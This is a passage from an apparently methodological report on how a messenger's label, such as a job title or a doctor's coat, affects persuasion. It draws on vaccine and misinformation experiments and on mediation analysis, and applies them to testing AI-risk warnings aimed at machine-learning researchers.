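| Corriveau, Kinzler and Harris | Visible accuracy in naming objects | Native or foreign accent | Four- and five-year-olds followed accuracy | Obvious errors; children rather than professionals |
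| Frey and colleagues | University degree | Similar level of education | Degree won on facts; even split on opinions | Only two of the four combinations; no baseline |

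## Whether a label can change one attribute and leave the other alone

Experimenters can't directly set a person's beliefs about a messenger, so they change something the person sees, such as a job title, a test score or a coat, and hope that she draws only the conclusion they intended. But people who learn one fact about a stranger usually guess several more. In the counting experiment by Rascle and colleagues, the label was supposed to change only the instructor's university, yet students thought the instructor from their own university was more expert.

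Random assignment makes the group shown one label similar, on average, to the group shown the other, but participants can still perceive differences between the two messengers that the experimenter didn't intend.

### Information equivalence

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, set out the condition a label has to meet. Let Z be the label, which the experimenter sets to 0 or 1 at random. D is what a reader believes about the attribute of interest, and B is everything else she believes about the messenger that could affect her answer. The label is *information equivalent* if, for every reader i,

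Bᵢ(Z = 1) = Bᵢ(Z = 0),

meaning that her other beliefs would be the same whichever label she saw. Any difference that the label makes to her answers must then come through D. If the condition fails, the difference in answers has no necessary relationship to the effect of D, and could even point the other way.

The beliefs a label must leave unchanged depend on which effect an experimenter wants to estimate. Estimating either identity effect requires a label that doesn't change how competent the messenger seems. Only the effect net of credibility also requires a label that doesn't change how trustworthy the messenger seems. A label that changes perceived trustworthiness but not perceived competence can therefore be used to estimate the other identity effect, but not the one net of credibility.

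Dafoe and colleagues expect most labels to change more than one attribute. Readers who know which attributes tend to go together will infer one from another, and they are right to do so. The researchers tested this in 2015 with 3,080 Americans, who read about a country developing nuclear weapons and said whether they would support attacking it. Some read that it was a democracy and others that it was not. Participants also answered questions about ten other features of the country, such as its wealth, its main religion and its trade with the United States. These questions were about the country ten years earlier, to discourage people from treating the answers as consequences of its present government.

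In the simplest version of the story, the label changed beliefs about all ten features. Participants thought the democracy was more likely to be rich, mostly white and Christian, and allied with the United States. Their reluctance to attack it could have come from any of these beliefs. Telling participants to consider the situation in the abstract made no difference.

Checks like these are called *placebo tests* because they look for an effect where there should be none. A label can pass one and still violate the condition, since the test compares averages and the condition applies to each reader. If an experimenter adds "works at Anthropic" to a warning, some readers may suspect the messenger of promoting his company's technology, while others may think he wouldn't criticise his employer without good reason. Average perceived honesty might then stay the same even if the label changed almost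 every reader's opinion of him.

### Group labels as bundles

Labels for groups are especially likely to change several beliefs at once. Sen and Wasow (2016), *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, argue that researchers should treat race as a collection of elements that they can study separately. A news article quoted in Wasow (2015), *Race as a ‘Bundle of Sticks’ featured on Vox*, lists skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status among these elements.

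Sen and Wasow propose two kinds of study. The first exposes people to a cue of race, such as a name, and measures the cue's effect. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, had similarly recommended studying perceptions of a trait, which an experimenter can change, instead of the trait itself. The second kind compares members of the same group who differ in one element that can change.

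A job title also implies several attributes at once. "Machine-learning researcher" suggests technical training, but also a certain salary, a few likely employers and perhaps an opinion about AI. A study that shows people this title measures their combined effect. That is enough for a campaigner choosing speakers, but it doesn't separate knowledge from shared identity. A study that compares two machine-learning researchers, one of whom attends the same conferences as the reader, comes closer to isolating shared identity. But it measures only the effect of sharing conferences, and doesn't show how researchers would treat a well-informed outsider.

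A harder problem arises when competence is part of the identity itself. Wasow and Sen (2025), in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, point out that nearly everything else about a person comes after race, so a researcher who controls for those later characteristics may remove part of what she wants to measure. Similarly, people become machine-learning researchers partly by acquiring technical knowledge, and they acquire more of it on the job. Someone might object that asking what membership adds when competence is held fixed is like asking what being a doctor adds apart from knowing medicine.

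The objection is only partly right, because a researcher can belong to the field without knowing much about whether anyone could control a superintelligence. But when the warning is about how quickly models are improving, membership and expertise overlap so much that an experimenter may struggle to find a believable messenger who has only one of them.

### White coats and flu vaccines

The best example of a label that may have changed both attributes comes from a vaccination experiment. For *Experimental Evidence on the Effectiveness of Nonexperts for Improving Vaccine Demand*, Alsan and Eichmeyer (2024) recruited 2,893 Black and White American men who had no college education and had not yet had that season's flu vaccine. Each man watched a video in which one of ten actors recommended the vaccine. In the standard 40-second script, the actor explained, for example, that the vaccine halves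 the chance of catching flu.

Five of the actors were Black and five were White. An actor wore a laboratory coat, a tie and a stethoscope when he played the expert, and a plain white short-sleeved shirt when he played the layperson. Alsan and Eichmeyer gave every actor the same clothes for each role and controlled the lighting, intonation and speaking rate. The scripts for the two roles differed only in that the layperson said "can't" where the expert said "cannot".

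Only Black respondents saw both experts and laypeople, and all the laypeople they saw were Black. The table shows how these 845 men responded. Intentions are average stated likelihoods, converted to a 0–100 scale.

| Outcome | Black expert | Change with Black layperson | p-value | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rating of the speaker as a source of medical advice (standard deviations)** | 0 | −0.54 | below 0.001 | 845 |
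| **Rating of the message (standard deviations)** | 0 | −0.08 | 0.23 | 845 |
| **Intention to have the flu vaccine** | 37 | +1.9 | 0.46 | 845 |
| **Intention to have the COVID-19 vaccine** | 43 | +8.8 | 0.003 | 592 |
| **Flu vaccination reported later, self or household (%)** | 38 | +15 | 0.075 | 151 |

The men thought the layperson was a clearly worse source of medical advice, but he was at least as persuasive. The evidence that he was more persuasive is mixed. The rise in willingness to take the COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely to be due to chance, but the video was about flu, and their intention to get the flu vaccine barely changed.

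The evidence on actual vaccination is much weaker, because 82% of the 845 men didn't answer the follow-up survey. Similar proportions dropped out of each group, but the men who remained differed between groups. Those who had seen a layperson were 26 percentage points more likely to have a regular doctor and 19 points more likely to be married, and they had been more inclined to get vaccinated even before the video. When Alsan and Eichmeyer adjusted for a wider set of characteristics, the estimate stayed at 15 points. But it falls to 8 points, and is far from statistically significant, if only the respondent's own vaccination is counted and not his household's. If everyone who dropped out went unvaccinated, the estimate falls from 15 points to 3.7.

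The experiment also omits some combinations from a full factorial design. No respondent saw a White layperson, and White respondents saw only experts. Every actor had recorded the lay version, but Alsan and Eichmeyer left these combinations out to keep enough men in each group, and because their practical question was whether laypeople could stand in for scarce Black doctors. The experiment therefore can't show whether a plain shirt would have helped a White speaker, or whether White men would have responded to it in the same way.

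### What the coat changed

Alsan and Eichmeyer had asked a separate sample of online workers to rate the actors. Black workers rated the same man 1.74 standard deviations less educated in the shirt than in the coat. They also rated him 0.58 standard deviations less attractive and perhaps 0.30 standard deviations younger, though the age difference was not quite significant.

Alsan and Eichmeyer intended the difference in perceived education. But in the United States education is a sign of class as well as knowledge, and none of the men watching had been to college. An actor who seemed less educated may therefore have seemed both less qualified and more like them. This goes further than an ordinary side effect of a label, because a single belief about the actor's education could change both attributes.

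Alsan and Eichmeyer explain their result roughly as a trade-off between experts' qualifications and their greater social distance from poorer people, which may make experts less credible where trust is low. If they are right, the coat that was meant to signal more expertise also signaled less shared identity.

The linear model from the start of the report shows how misleading this could be. In the invented figures, competence was worth 6 points of persuasion and membership 4. Let ΔC be the change in perceived competence that a coat produces, and ΔM the change in the share of viewers who see the speaker as one of them. The effect of the coat is then

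6·ΔC + 4·ΔM.

If the coat raises perceived competence by 0.4 and lowers the share by 0.8, its effect is 2.4 − 3.2, or −0.8 points. An experimenter who assumed that the coat changed only perceived expertise would conclude that expertise makes a messenger less persuasive, although in this example it persuades people more than membership does.

The evidence for social distance is indirect, because Alsan and Eichmeyer report no measure of whether viewers saw the speaker as someone like themselves. They mention another possibility, that people see doctors as serving insurers or drug companies. One respondent complained of the "Medical industry using mind games to get people to buy their nonsense". On that account, the coat made the speaker less trustworthy because of his presumed interests, and shared identity need not have played a part. A third possibility is that some men disliked an authority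 figure telling them what to do. *Persuasion in Health*, Alsan and Eichmeyer's 2019 registration of the experiment, described the attribute they would vary as "authority". Attractiveness is a poor explanation, since the actors were less attractive in the shirt.

The lay speaker's advantage was largest among men who had never had a flu vaccine, whose willingness to take the COVID-19 vaccine was 15 points higher if they saw him. This doesn't help to choose between the explanations, because such men may feel far removed from doctors, suspect their motives, or resent their authority.

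The comparison between Black and White experts was supposed to change only the speaker's race, since both wore the coat. Black respondents rated the Black expert 0.18 standard deviations higher, but were not significantly more willing to take either vaccine. This is only weak evidence against the idea that closeness to the speaker persuades people, because the estimate for the COVID-19 vaccine is compatible with anything from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 10, so shared race could have helped as much as the plain shirt did.

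A racial label also changes other beliefs about a messenger. *Investigator Racial Diversity and Clinical Trial Participation* (Alsan et al., 2023) reports a different experiment, in which Black respondents were more interested in joining a clinical study if its leader was Black. Perceived trustworthiness best explained the pattern. In the vaccine experiment, some White experts added that the medical community may have broken people's trust in the past. This raised Black respondents' rating of the message by 0.14 standard deviations, the same as having a Black expert deliver the standard script. So some of what viewers inferred from the speaker's race may have been goodwill, which a speaker of another race could also show by what he said.

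### Stating the other attributes

The most common remedy is to tell every reader the attributes they might otherwise guess. An experimenter could describe a machine-learning researcher and a risk analyst as having the same publications on AI control, so that readers don't have to infer competence from the job title.

Dafoe and colleagues found that stating an attribute reduces differences in what people assume about it and closely related attributes, but seldom eliminates them, and doesn't reduce differences in other assumptions. In their nuclear weapons experiment, describing the country's trade and alliances narrowed the differences in beliefs about these, but left large differences in beliefs about its religion and wealth. They found much the same when they repeated a study in which Americans judged a welfare applicant named either Emily or Latoya. Adding an assessment of her quality as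 a worker reduced the differences in beliefs about her work history and criminal record, but people still drew different conclusions about whether she had grown up poor and whether she would soon have another child.

Bayes' theorem shows why giving two messengers the same credentials may not make them seem equally expert. Suppose a reader thinks that 60% of machine-learning researchers are competent to judge whether AI is controllable, but only 20% of risk analysts are. She then learns that the messenger has published ten papers on the subject, which she considers six times as likely if he is competent as if he is not. Her odds that he is competent rise from 1.5 to 9 if he is a researcher and from 0.25 to 1.5 if he is an analyst, which are probabilities of 90% and 60%. The gap between the two has shrunk only from 40 percentage points to 30. For the analyst to reach 90%, his record would have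 to be 36 times as likely if he were competent as if he were not.

Adding facts can make the problem worse. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a story that places the country in the Middle East. Location would no longer differ between the two versions, but beliefs about religion might differ more, since democracy and a Muslim majority go together even less often there than in the world as a whole. Similarly, if an experimenter says that both the researcher and the risk analyst have built large models, readers may wonder why the analyst stopped and decide that he left because he was frightened or wasn't good enough.

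The order in which people receive information also matters. Leavitt and Rivera-Burgos (2024), in *Audit Experiments of Racial Discrimination and the Importance of Symmetry*, examine studies in which researchers email politicians under invented names and count the replies. Some of these studies state the sender's party in the email so that politicians won't guess it from his race. But politicians see the name before they decide whether to open the email. Those who don't open it never learn the party, so their failure to reply may still reflect a guess about it.

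This problem can distort the result even if the name doesn't affect who opens the email. If 60% of politicians open every email and the rest open none, a 10-point difference in replies among those who read the messages will look like 6 points overall. Leavitt and Rivera-Burgos suggest either putting both facts where people see them before opening, such as in the sender's name and the subject line, or making sure the name doesn't affect opening and putting both facts inside the email.

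A survey about AI warnings has the same weakness if it shows the messenger's job title first and record later, because some people will quit in between. In the vaccine experiment, White men were about 2 points more likely to abandon the survey if the speaker was Black, although the difference was only marginally significant.

An experimenter can also show the messenger's record to some readers and withhold it from others. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018), in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, show how such designs can estimate how much effect a label still has once people know a particular fact. If a colleague's advantage over an outsider shrinks when readers see both records, part of that advantage probably came from guesses about the records. But Dafoe and colleagues note that this inference needs an assumption much like information equivalence, because showing the record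 must change only what readers believe about that record. A list of papers at machine-learning conferences would violate this assumption, since a machine-learning researcher would also learn from it that the author is a fellow researcher.

### Conjoint profiles

In a *conjoint* experiment, each messenger has a profile that lists many attributes, such as profession, degree, employer and record of predictions, so readers have less to guess. The experimenter varies all the attributes at random and can then estimate the average effect of each.

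Dafoe and colleagues treat this as an elaborate way of stating the other attributes, with the same basic limit. Readers can still guess at whatever the profile omits, and every line can suggest something about the others. An experimenter may include a doctorate in computer science as a measure of competence, but machine-learning researchers may read it as a sign that the messenger is one of them. Randomising the degree separately from the profession doesn't help with this, because the degree would still change beliefs about both competence and shared identity.

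Long profiles can also tire readers, and random combinations of attributes can be hard to believe. Readers would wonder how someone who had never studied computing became an AI company's chief scientist. The experimenter can remove such profiles, but she needs well-informed outsiders and ignorant insiders, and those are among the combinations that readers find strange.

A real person is at least believable. If an experimenter attributes a warning to Jacob Coxon, readers who know of him already have opinions about his background, so the label gives them less to infer. Dafoe and colleagues found that naming a real country, Iran, reduced the differences in what people assumed about it but didn't remove them. They expect naming to help least when people know little about the person or thing named. Comparing two real messengers would also bring back the original difficulty, because they differ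 in so many ways.

### Making membership a matter of chance

The remedy that worked best for Dafoe and colleagues was to let chance decide whether the country in the story remained a democracy. In one version of the nuclear weapons experiment, a gunman had shot the president of a fragile democracy. In some stories the president survived and the country stayed democratic, while in others he died and the army took over. Because the outcome was due to luck, readers had less reason to think that the two countries had been different beforehand, and most of the differences in readers' other beliefs about them became much smaller.

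The approach can introduce new differences. A president who survives an assassination attempt may win sympathy, so Dafoe and colleagues also ran a version in which the target was a dictator and his death led to democracy. The effect of the shooting reversed, as it should have if readers cared mainly about the type of government. In another of their experiments, a lottery decided which employees received subsidised childcare. Readers still drew different conclusions about the firm depending on whether an employee had won, possibly because winning suggested that plenty of places were available.

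Dafoe and colleagues find it hard to imagine an event that would assign race at random, but such an event could assign a profession. A story might describe two equally able graduates who applied for the same training programme in machine learning, which chose between them by lottery. The winner became a researcher and the loser a risk analyst. Readers would have no reason to think that the researcher had been cleverer to begin with, but they would still expect him to have learned more about AI since. The experimenter would therefore also have to state what each of them now knows.

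### Asking other people what a label implies

Before the main study, an experimenter can show a label to a separate sample, as Ecker and Antonio did, and drop it if it changes beliefs about an attribute it was meant to leave alone. Alsan and Eichmeyer learned only from their own separate sample that the coat affected how attractive people found the messenger.

Such a check can detect a problem but not solve it, and it covers only the questions the experimenter asks. Alsan and Eichmeyer asked about age, education and attractiveness. They did not report asking whether the speaker seemed to be "someone like me", although their explanation depends on that belief. A check with a small sample can also miss a problem. Their estimate for age uses 102 observations and is compatible with both no difference and a difference of more than 0.6 standard deviations.

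The raters also have to resemble the eventual audience. White online workers rated Black men in white coats as 2.84 standard deviations less educated than White men in the same coats, while Black workers' ratings showed no significant difference. So for White viewers, race also signaled expertise. An experimenter who asks the general public what "alignment researcher" implies will learn very little about what it implies to people who train models for a living, some of whom may see alignment researchers as a rival camp.

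### Using several labels for each attribute

A single label may have peculiarities unrelated to the attribute it stands for. About 90% of people in the United States with the surname Washington are Black, according to Wasow and Sen, so the name is a strong signal of race. It is also the name of the first president. An experimenter who uses several names can check whether her result depends on any one of them.

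Alsan and Eichmeyer used several actors for the same reason, and found no sign that the effect of the plain shirt depended on who wore it. Using more actors could average out the quirks of a particular face, but all the experts wore the same coat, which suggested education, class and the medical profession together. Several labels for expertise, such as a coat, years of experience and a record of correct advice, would have been more informative, as long as they didn't all suggest social distance equally.

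If they suggest it to different degrees, an experimenter can use the difference. Suppose separate raters report that a coat raises perceived competence by 0.5 and lowers shared identity by 0.5, while a record of correct advice also raises competence by 0.5 but lowers shared identity by only 0.1. In the main study, the coat adds 1 point of persuasion and the record adds 2.6. If β is the effect of competence and γ that of shared identity, then

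0.5β − 0.5γ = 1

0.5β − 0.1γ = 2.6.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives γ = 4, and so β = 6. Using the two labels together recovers both effects, even though neither label changed only one attribute.

The calculation assumes that the effects add up, that the ratings are accurate, and that neither label changes any other belief that matters. The last assumption is the most doubtful. If the coat also takes away 1 point by making the speaker seem to work for drug companies, the true effect of shared identity is only 1.5 points, and the experimenter has overstated it by more than half. She could measure that suspicion and add a third label, but each further belief needs another label that affects it differently. She can also include only the beliefs she has thought of.

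## Whether perceived credibility carries the effect of membership

If every available label changes several beliefs about the messenger, an experimenter can measure those beliefs and estimate how much of the persuasion came through each. Psychologists call this *mediation analysis*, and they call each such belief a *mediator*. Hornsey and Imani used it to find that ratings of a critic's intentions, but not of his experience, accounted for the gap between Australian and foreign critics.

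The method seems to measure both identity effects directly, as the part of the label's effect that does not pass through the mediator. That part is the identity effect net of competence if the mediator is perceived competence, and net of credibility if the mediator covers both components of credibility.

### How the calculation works

Suppose some machine-learning researchers read a warning from a colleague, and others read the same warning from an outsider. They all rate the messenger's competence and say how likely they think the danger is. The analyst then takes four steps:

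1. She subtracts the outsider's readers' average belief in the danger from the colleague's readers' average. This is the *total effect* of the label.
2. She does the same with the competence ratings, which gives the shift in the mediator.
3. She compares readers who saw the same label but rated the messenger differently, to find how much belief rises with each extra unit of perceived competence.
4. She multiplies the shift by the value of a unit. The product is the *indirect effect*, and the rest of the total is the *direct effect*.

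The formula is

total effect = direct effect + (shift in the mediator × effect of one unit of the mediator on belief).

*The persuasive effects of social cues and source effects on misinformation susceptibility* (Traberg, Harjani and colleagues, 2024) gives a numerical example, although its mediator was a belief about other people rather than about a messenger. In one experiment, participants learned that most earlier participants had judged a misleading headline either reliable or unreliable. On a seven-point scale, they rated such headlines at 2.83 if others had endorsed them and 2.23 if others had rejected them, a total effect of 0.60. They also estimated that 61% of the public would believe the endorsed headlines, compared with 32% for the rejected ones. Each of those 29 percentage points corresponded to about 0.022 on the rating scale, so the indirect effect through this estimate was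 0.63 and the direct effect was −0.03.

The estimates of public opinion seem to account for the whole effect. But the direct effect could plausibly be anywhere from −0.34 to 0.27, so nearly half of the total effect might not depend on those estimates. Traberg and colleagues also point out that people who already find a headline reliable may assume that the public does too. They call the mediation results "suggestive, but not conclusive".

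### News from one's own political side

The best-known use of the method for shared identity is *Birds of a feather are persuaded together* (2022), by Cecilie Traberg and Sander van der Linden. They showed people simulated social media posts from real news outlets, first in a pilot with 656 participants and then in a preregistered experiment with 150 Americans. Liberals and conservatives both judged misinformation to be more accurate when it came from an outlet whose politics matched their own. Both groups also rated these outlets as more credible and less slanted, and perceived credibility mediated the effect of shared politics on accuracy judgments. The outlet's politics affected liberals' judgments more than conservatives'.

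This seems to support the view that membership persuades because people take it as evidence of reliability, but people also have experience of real outlets. A liberal may distrust a conservative outlet because she remembers stories it got wrong, so her low rating may reflect its record as well as its politics. A single measure of credibility also can't show whether she doubts the outlet's knowledge or its honesty.

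Later work confirms the total effect more clearly than the explanation. Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2024), in *Gamified inoculation reduces susceptibility to misinformation from political ingroups*, asked 657 people to rate the reliability of misleading headlines. The average rating was 3.36 when the headlines came from outlets that shared the participant's politics, 3.02 when they came from outlets on the other side, and 2.91 when no outlet was named. So in-group outlets gained influence and out-group outlets didn't lose any, much as Barnum and Markovsky had found with admirers of Klee.

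The researchers then sorted the outlets by how participants themselves saw them. Outlets seen as neither left-wing nor right-wing scored 3.40, about the same as in-group outlets. This fits an explanation based on credibility better than one based on loyalty, since a neutral outlet belongs to neither side. The evidence is weak, though, because people who see an outlet as neutral may differ in other ways from people who see it as partisan.

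*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association (APA), repeats the finding that credibility ratings mediate the effect of political allegiance. This shows that psychologists take the finding seriously, but the statement does not test it again. The two 2024 papers come from the same Cambridge group as the original.

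### Why the rating may not be a cause

Random assignment makes the readers of the two labels comparable, but it doesn't do this for readers who saw the same label and rated the messenger differently. The third step of the analysis depends on comparing those readers. Acharya and colleagues describe this as "breaking" the experimental design, because it uses data that nobody randomised.

Imai (2011), in *Causal Mechanisms*, presents *sequential ignorability*, the assumption that would make the comparison valid, and argues that even experiments need it. The assumption has two parts. First, the label must be unrelated to anything else that affects the mediator or the outcome, which random assignment ensures. Second, among readers with the same label and the same measured characteristics, the mediator must vary as if randomly assigned. Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*,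 conclude that analyses of non-randomised mediators are likely to be biased.

A researcher who already fears superintelligence, for example, is more likely both to believe Jacob Coxon's warning about AI and to call him an expert. Someone who simply likes him may do both for that reason. The message can also affect how credible he seems. People find repeated statements truer, and *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) reports that they also find the person making those statements more credible. A reader who has met Coxon's argument several times might therefore believe it more and think better of him, even if her opinion of him did not persuade her.

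Asking readers to rate the messenger before they see his warning would stop the message from affecting the rating. Liking him or already agreeing with him could still affect it, since readers can often guess what an AI researcher who has just resigned is about to say. Giving the rating first might also change how they read the warning. Ecker and Antonio suspected this kind of effect when their students became sceptical of corrections.

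### The same data with opposite conclusions

Suppose that labeling the messenger a colleague raises readers' belief in the danger by 6 points on a 100-point scale and raises perceived competence by 0.8 units. Among readers who saw the same label, each extra unit of perceived competence goes with 5 more points of belief. The indirect effect through perceived competence is then 0.8 × 5, or 4 points, which leaves 2 points for everything else. An analyst would conclude that a colleague persuades mainly by seeming more competent.

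But readers also differ in how worried they were beforehand. Suppose competence ratings have a standard deviation of one unit among readers with the same label. Suppose also that a reader who was one standard deviation more worried than average rates the messenger half a unit higher and, independently of that rating, ends up 5 points more convinced. The apparent value of a unit of competence is then too high by 0.5 × 5, or 2.5 points. Its true value is also 2.5 points, so only 2 of the 6 points pass through competence and the other 4 do not.

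From the same data, the analyst would now conclude that most of the colleague's advantage does not come from seeming competent. The table shows how the split depends on the value of a unit.

| True value of one unit of competence | Points through competence | Points by other routes |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 3.75 | 3 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 6 |

The table is also a simple *sensitivity analysis*, which shows how wrong an assumption must be before the conclusion changes. Imai proposes this kind of check for mediation studies. Here, competence is no longer the main route if its true value is below 3.75 points per unit, a bias of 1.25. A hidden cause that raised the rating by 0.5 units and belief by 2.5 points would be enough to produce that bias.

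To judge whether such a cause is likely, the analyst could ask readers, before showing them the label, how worried they are. If prior worry has about half that influence, she can be somewhat more confident in her conclusion. She can also adjust for it, which removes that source of bias but not any she didn't measure. A sensitivity analysis doesn't establish the true value, but it is more informative than saying that credibility "fully mediated" the effect.

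### Randomising credibility

The obvious remedy is to vary perceived competence experimentally instead of relying on existing differences between readers. Suppose that a randomly assigned account of the messenger's record raises perceived competence by 0.6 units and belief by 1.5 points. A one-unit increase in perceived competence then raises belief by 2.5 points, regardless of what readers thought beforehand. This estimate is valid only if the account affects belief solely through perceived competence, so the account has to meet the condition of information equivalence.

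*When Do Sources Persuade?* (2022) reports an experiment of this type, in which researchers invented a news outlet, randomly portrayed it as more or less credible, and gave people opinion articles attributed to its editorial board. They independently varied the articles' political slant. According to *Replication Data for: When Do Sources Persuade?*, they invented an outlet because most earlier research took credibility as given, which can cause severe confounding.

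The descriptions changed trust in the outlet for up to ten days, but their effect on persuasion was mixed. Higher credibility made arguments on the more partisan topics somewhat more persuasive, mostly when the outlet argued for conservative positions, but it had no such effect on a less politicised issue. So credibility ratings can rise considerably without changing opinion much, and an analyst who measured trust and assumed that it persuades could easily overestimate its effect.

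Traberg and her colleagues later ran an experiment that randomised credibility separately from political similarity. Her doctoral thesis, *The Social Cognition of Misinformation and Implications for Psychological Interventions* (2025), presents it alongside the earlier mediation study, and the 2024 paper by Traberg, Harjani and colleagues gives the results. In the experiment, 790 American liberals and conservatives read about a fictitious outlet with either a liberal or a conservative slant. The outlet was described as known either for truthful and accurate reporting or for questionable stories with little basis in fact. Participants then rated misleading headlines from it on a seven-point scale.

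Credibility had a much larger effect than political similarity. It raised the average rating from 2.43 to 3.94, while similarity raised it from 2.93 to 3.46. Similarity added 0.75 points for an outlet with a good reputation but only 0.23 for one with a bad reputation, and the smaller effect was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The model that multiplies competence by trustworthiness predicts this pattern when membership serves as evidence of honesty.

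Traberg and colleagues conclude that similarity matters only when the source is credible. That is too strong, since an estimate of 0.23 is compatible with a modest effect or none. Ratings of the disreputable outlets were also close to the bottom of the scale, which left less room for a difference. On factual headlines, credibility again had a large effect, but similarity had no significant effect.

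The 0.75-point gap among reputable outlets looks like an effect of shared identity with credibility held constant, but participants may have believed the favourable description more readily when the outlet shared their politics.

Even with a perfect manipulation, differences between readers can make the estimate misleading. Bullock and colleagues warn that experiments cannot overcome certain threats to conclusions about mediators, and this can be one of them. Suppose half of the readers rate a colleague 1.6 units more competent than an outsider, but competence has no effect on what they believe. For the other half, each unit of competence raises belief by 10 points, but they rate colleagues and outsiders as equally competent. The average difference in rated competence is 0.8 units and the average effect of a unit is 5 points, so the formula gives an indirect effect of 4 points, even though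 no reader was persuaded through competence.

The formula can fail in a similar way if the label changes how strongly the mediator affects the outcome. *Three Mediation Stories Three Analytic Strategies* (2018) uses the example of a family that moves to a richer neighbourhood, where it sees less violence and so may suffer less depression. If violence affects people who moved and people who stayed differently, a single figure cannot describe its effect on both groups. Likewise, if researchers give more weight to a colleague's competence than to an outsider's, competence has a different effect under each label, and the size of the indirect effect depends on which of the two the analyst uses.

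### Comparing the label's effect with and without credentials

An experimenter can avoid some of these difficulties by asking a narrower question. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen's design shows the messenger's credentials to only some readers. The difference between colleague and outsider that remains among those readers is the *controlled direct effect*, the effect of the label when the mediator is held at a chosen level. The difference between the total effect and the controlled direct effect is the *eliminated effect*.

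In the invented example, the two possible values of competence now lead to different predictions. If a unit of competence adds 5 points, telling everyone that the messenger is equally competent should cut the colleague's lead from 6 points to 2. If it adds 2.5, the lead should fall only to 4. The experimenter doesn't have to compare readers who happened to rate the messenger differently, so she avoids the assumption that makes the usual method fail.

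But she learns less from this design. Acharya and colleagues note that it can't identify an indirect effect on its own, because the eliminated effect also includes any interaction between the label and the mediator. Traberg's results illustrate the problem. If, hypothetically, similarity would have added 0.5 points for an outlet whose reputation nobody mentioned, then stating a bad reputation would have roughly halved the effect of similarity, which would suggest that much of it ran through credibility. Stating a good reputation would have raised the effect by half, making the eliminated effect negative. Traberg's experiment had no version without a statement about credibility, so it can't show how either statement changed the effect.

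An experimenter should tell some readers that the messenger has strong credentials, tell others that the credentials are weak, and tell the rest nothing about them. She also has to check that readers see the messenger who shares their identity and the one who doesn't as equally competent when their credentials are identical.

### What a remaining identity effect would mean

Suppose the colleague still leads by 4 points when readers think both messengers equally competent. Those 4 points are an identity effect that excludes only competence, so they may still come from greater trust in the colleague.

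If readers still followed a colleague more than an outsider when they thought the two equally trustworthy, the view that membership is evidence of reliability would be hard to defend, but loyalty would not be the only other explanation. Readers may pay more attention to a colleague, as Rascle and colleagues suggested about pupils and their own teacher. They may understand him more easily because he uses the same terms they do, although an experimenter can rule this out by keeping the wording identical. On a question of value, they may also follow him because they expect him to want the same things they do.

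Measurement error can also produce a remaining effect. Suppose that all 6 points pass through competence and each unit of rated competence is worth 7.5 points, but random noise makes up 30% of the variation in ratings among readers with the same label. The regression estimate for a unit then falls to 5.25 points, so competence appears to account for only 4.2 of the 6 points, and the other 1.8 are mistaken for an identity effect. Measuring competence with several good questions instead of a single rough one would reduce this error. Noise and prior agreement bias the result in opposite directions, so the two errors may partly cancel out, but the analyst can't count on that.

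If membership had no remaining effect after accounting for perceived credibility, the experimenter still wouldn't know why members seem credible. Readers may have good evidence about their colleagues or may simply favour their own side. And if the group decides who counts as an expert, membership already influences the credibility ratings that readers give.

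## What existing tests of AI warnings can and cannot show

Measuring a messenger effect requires testing the same warning under at least two names. An analyst has to do this before asking how group membership or credibility produces the effect. People who test warnings about AI usually want to find the essay, slogan or news story that works best, so they compare finished messages that differ in author, style and argument at once. How much such a comparison shows about messengers depends on what else changed with the author and on who was reading, since an ML insider is a colleague to some audiences and a stranger to others.

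### Readings for machine-learning researchers

In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns ran a pilot survey of researchers randomly selected from authors at three leading machine-learning conferences. Of those contacted, 28 rated introductions to AI safety on scales from 1 to 7 for how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The table lists seven of the introductions by their combined ratings.

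| Order of preference | Author | Author's background |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt | Machine-learning researcher |
| 2 (tied) | Vael Gates | Not an AI researcher |
| 2 (tied) | Sam Bowman | Machine-learning researcher |
| 4 (tied) | John Schulman | Machine-learning researcher |
| 4 (tied) | Stuart Russell | AI professor and textbook author |
| Disliked | Ajeya Cotra | Risk analyst |
| Disliked most | Joe Carlsmith | Philosopher |

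The researchers preferred material aimed at people like them, which tended to be more technical, less philosophical and written by machine-learning researchers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) repeats this finding as background to a later survey. The finding doesn't show that researchers listen more to fellow researchers, because the author, style and content all changed together. Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote a philosophical essay about existential risk, while Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, wrote a series that drew on the behaviour of real systems and barely mentioned existential risk.

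For a question about authors, the sample size is the number of readings, which was only a handful, so more readers would not have helped. With 2,800 researchers, Gates and Burns would have known very precisely how popular Steinhardt's series was, but they would still have had only one series by that author.

Gates's own talk is the exception. Gates did not belong to the field, yet the talk was received as well as Bowman's essay and better than the pieces by Schulman and Russell, who did belong. So membership was not necessary for a good reception, or enough for the best one. But the talk reported what machine-learning researchers had said in interviews, so the audience was hearing largely from its own colleagues through Gates. The respondents could also see that Gates was running the survey, which may have made them more polite, although they criticised the materials freely in their comments.

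Writing style may also signal shared identity. Steinhardt, whom Field quotes, distinguishes an engineering approach to AI safety, which starts from problems in existing systems, from a philosophical one, which reasons abstractly about very advanced systems. A researcher who prefers the engineering approach may find it better supported, but she may also take it as a sign that the author shares her training. If so, removing names from the readings would not remove the cue of shared identity.

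The ratings also didn't measure persuasion. Readers can like an article because it is undemanding, and an introduction that hardly mentions extinction is easier to agree with than one that argues at length that it could happen. An article on an unrelated subject could have received the highest rating. To find out which article changed people's minds, Gates and Burns would have needed to ask them about the danger before and after reading.

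One recurring comment was that respondents wanted to hear from AI researchers. This is the pilot's most direct evidence that the author mattered, but it fits all three views of membership. A respondent might have wanted someone who knows how the systems work, someone with no reason to exaggerate, or a member of her own group.

### A random reading comes with a random author

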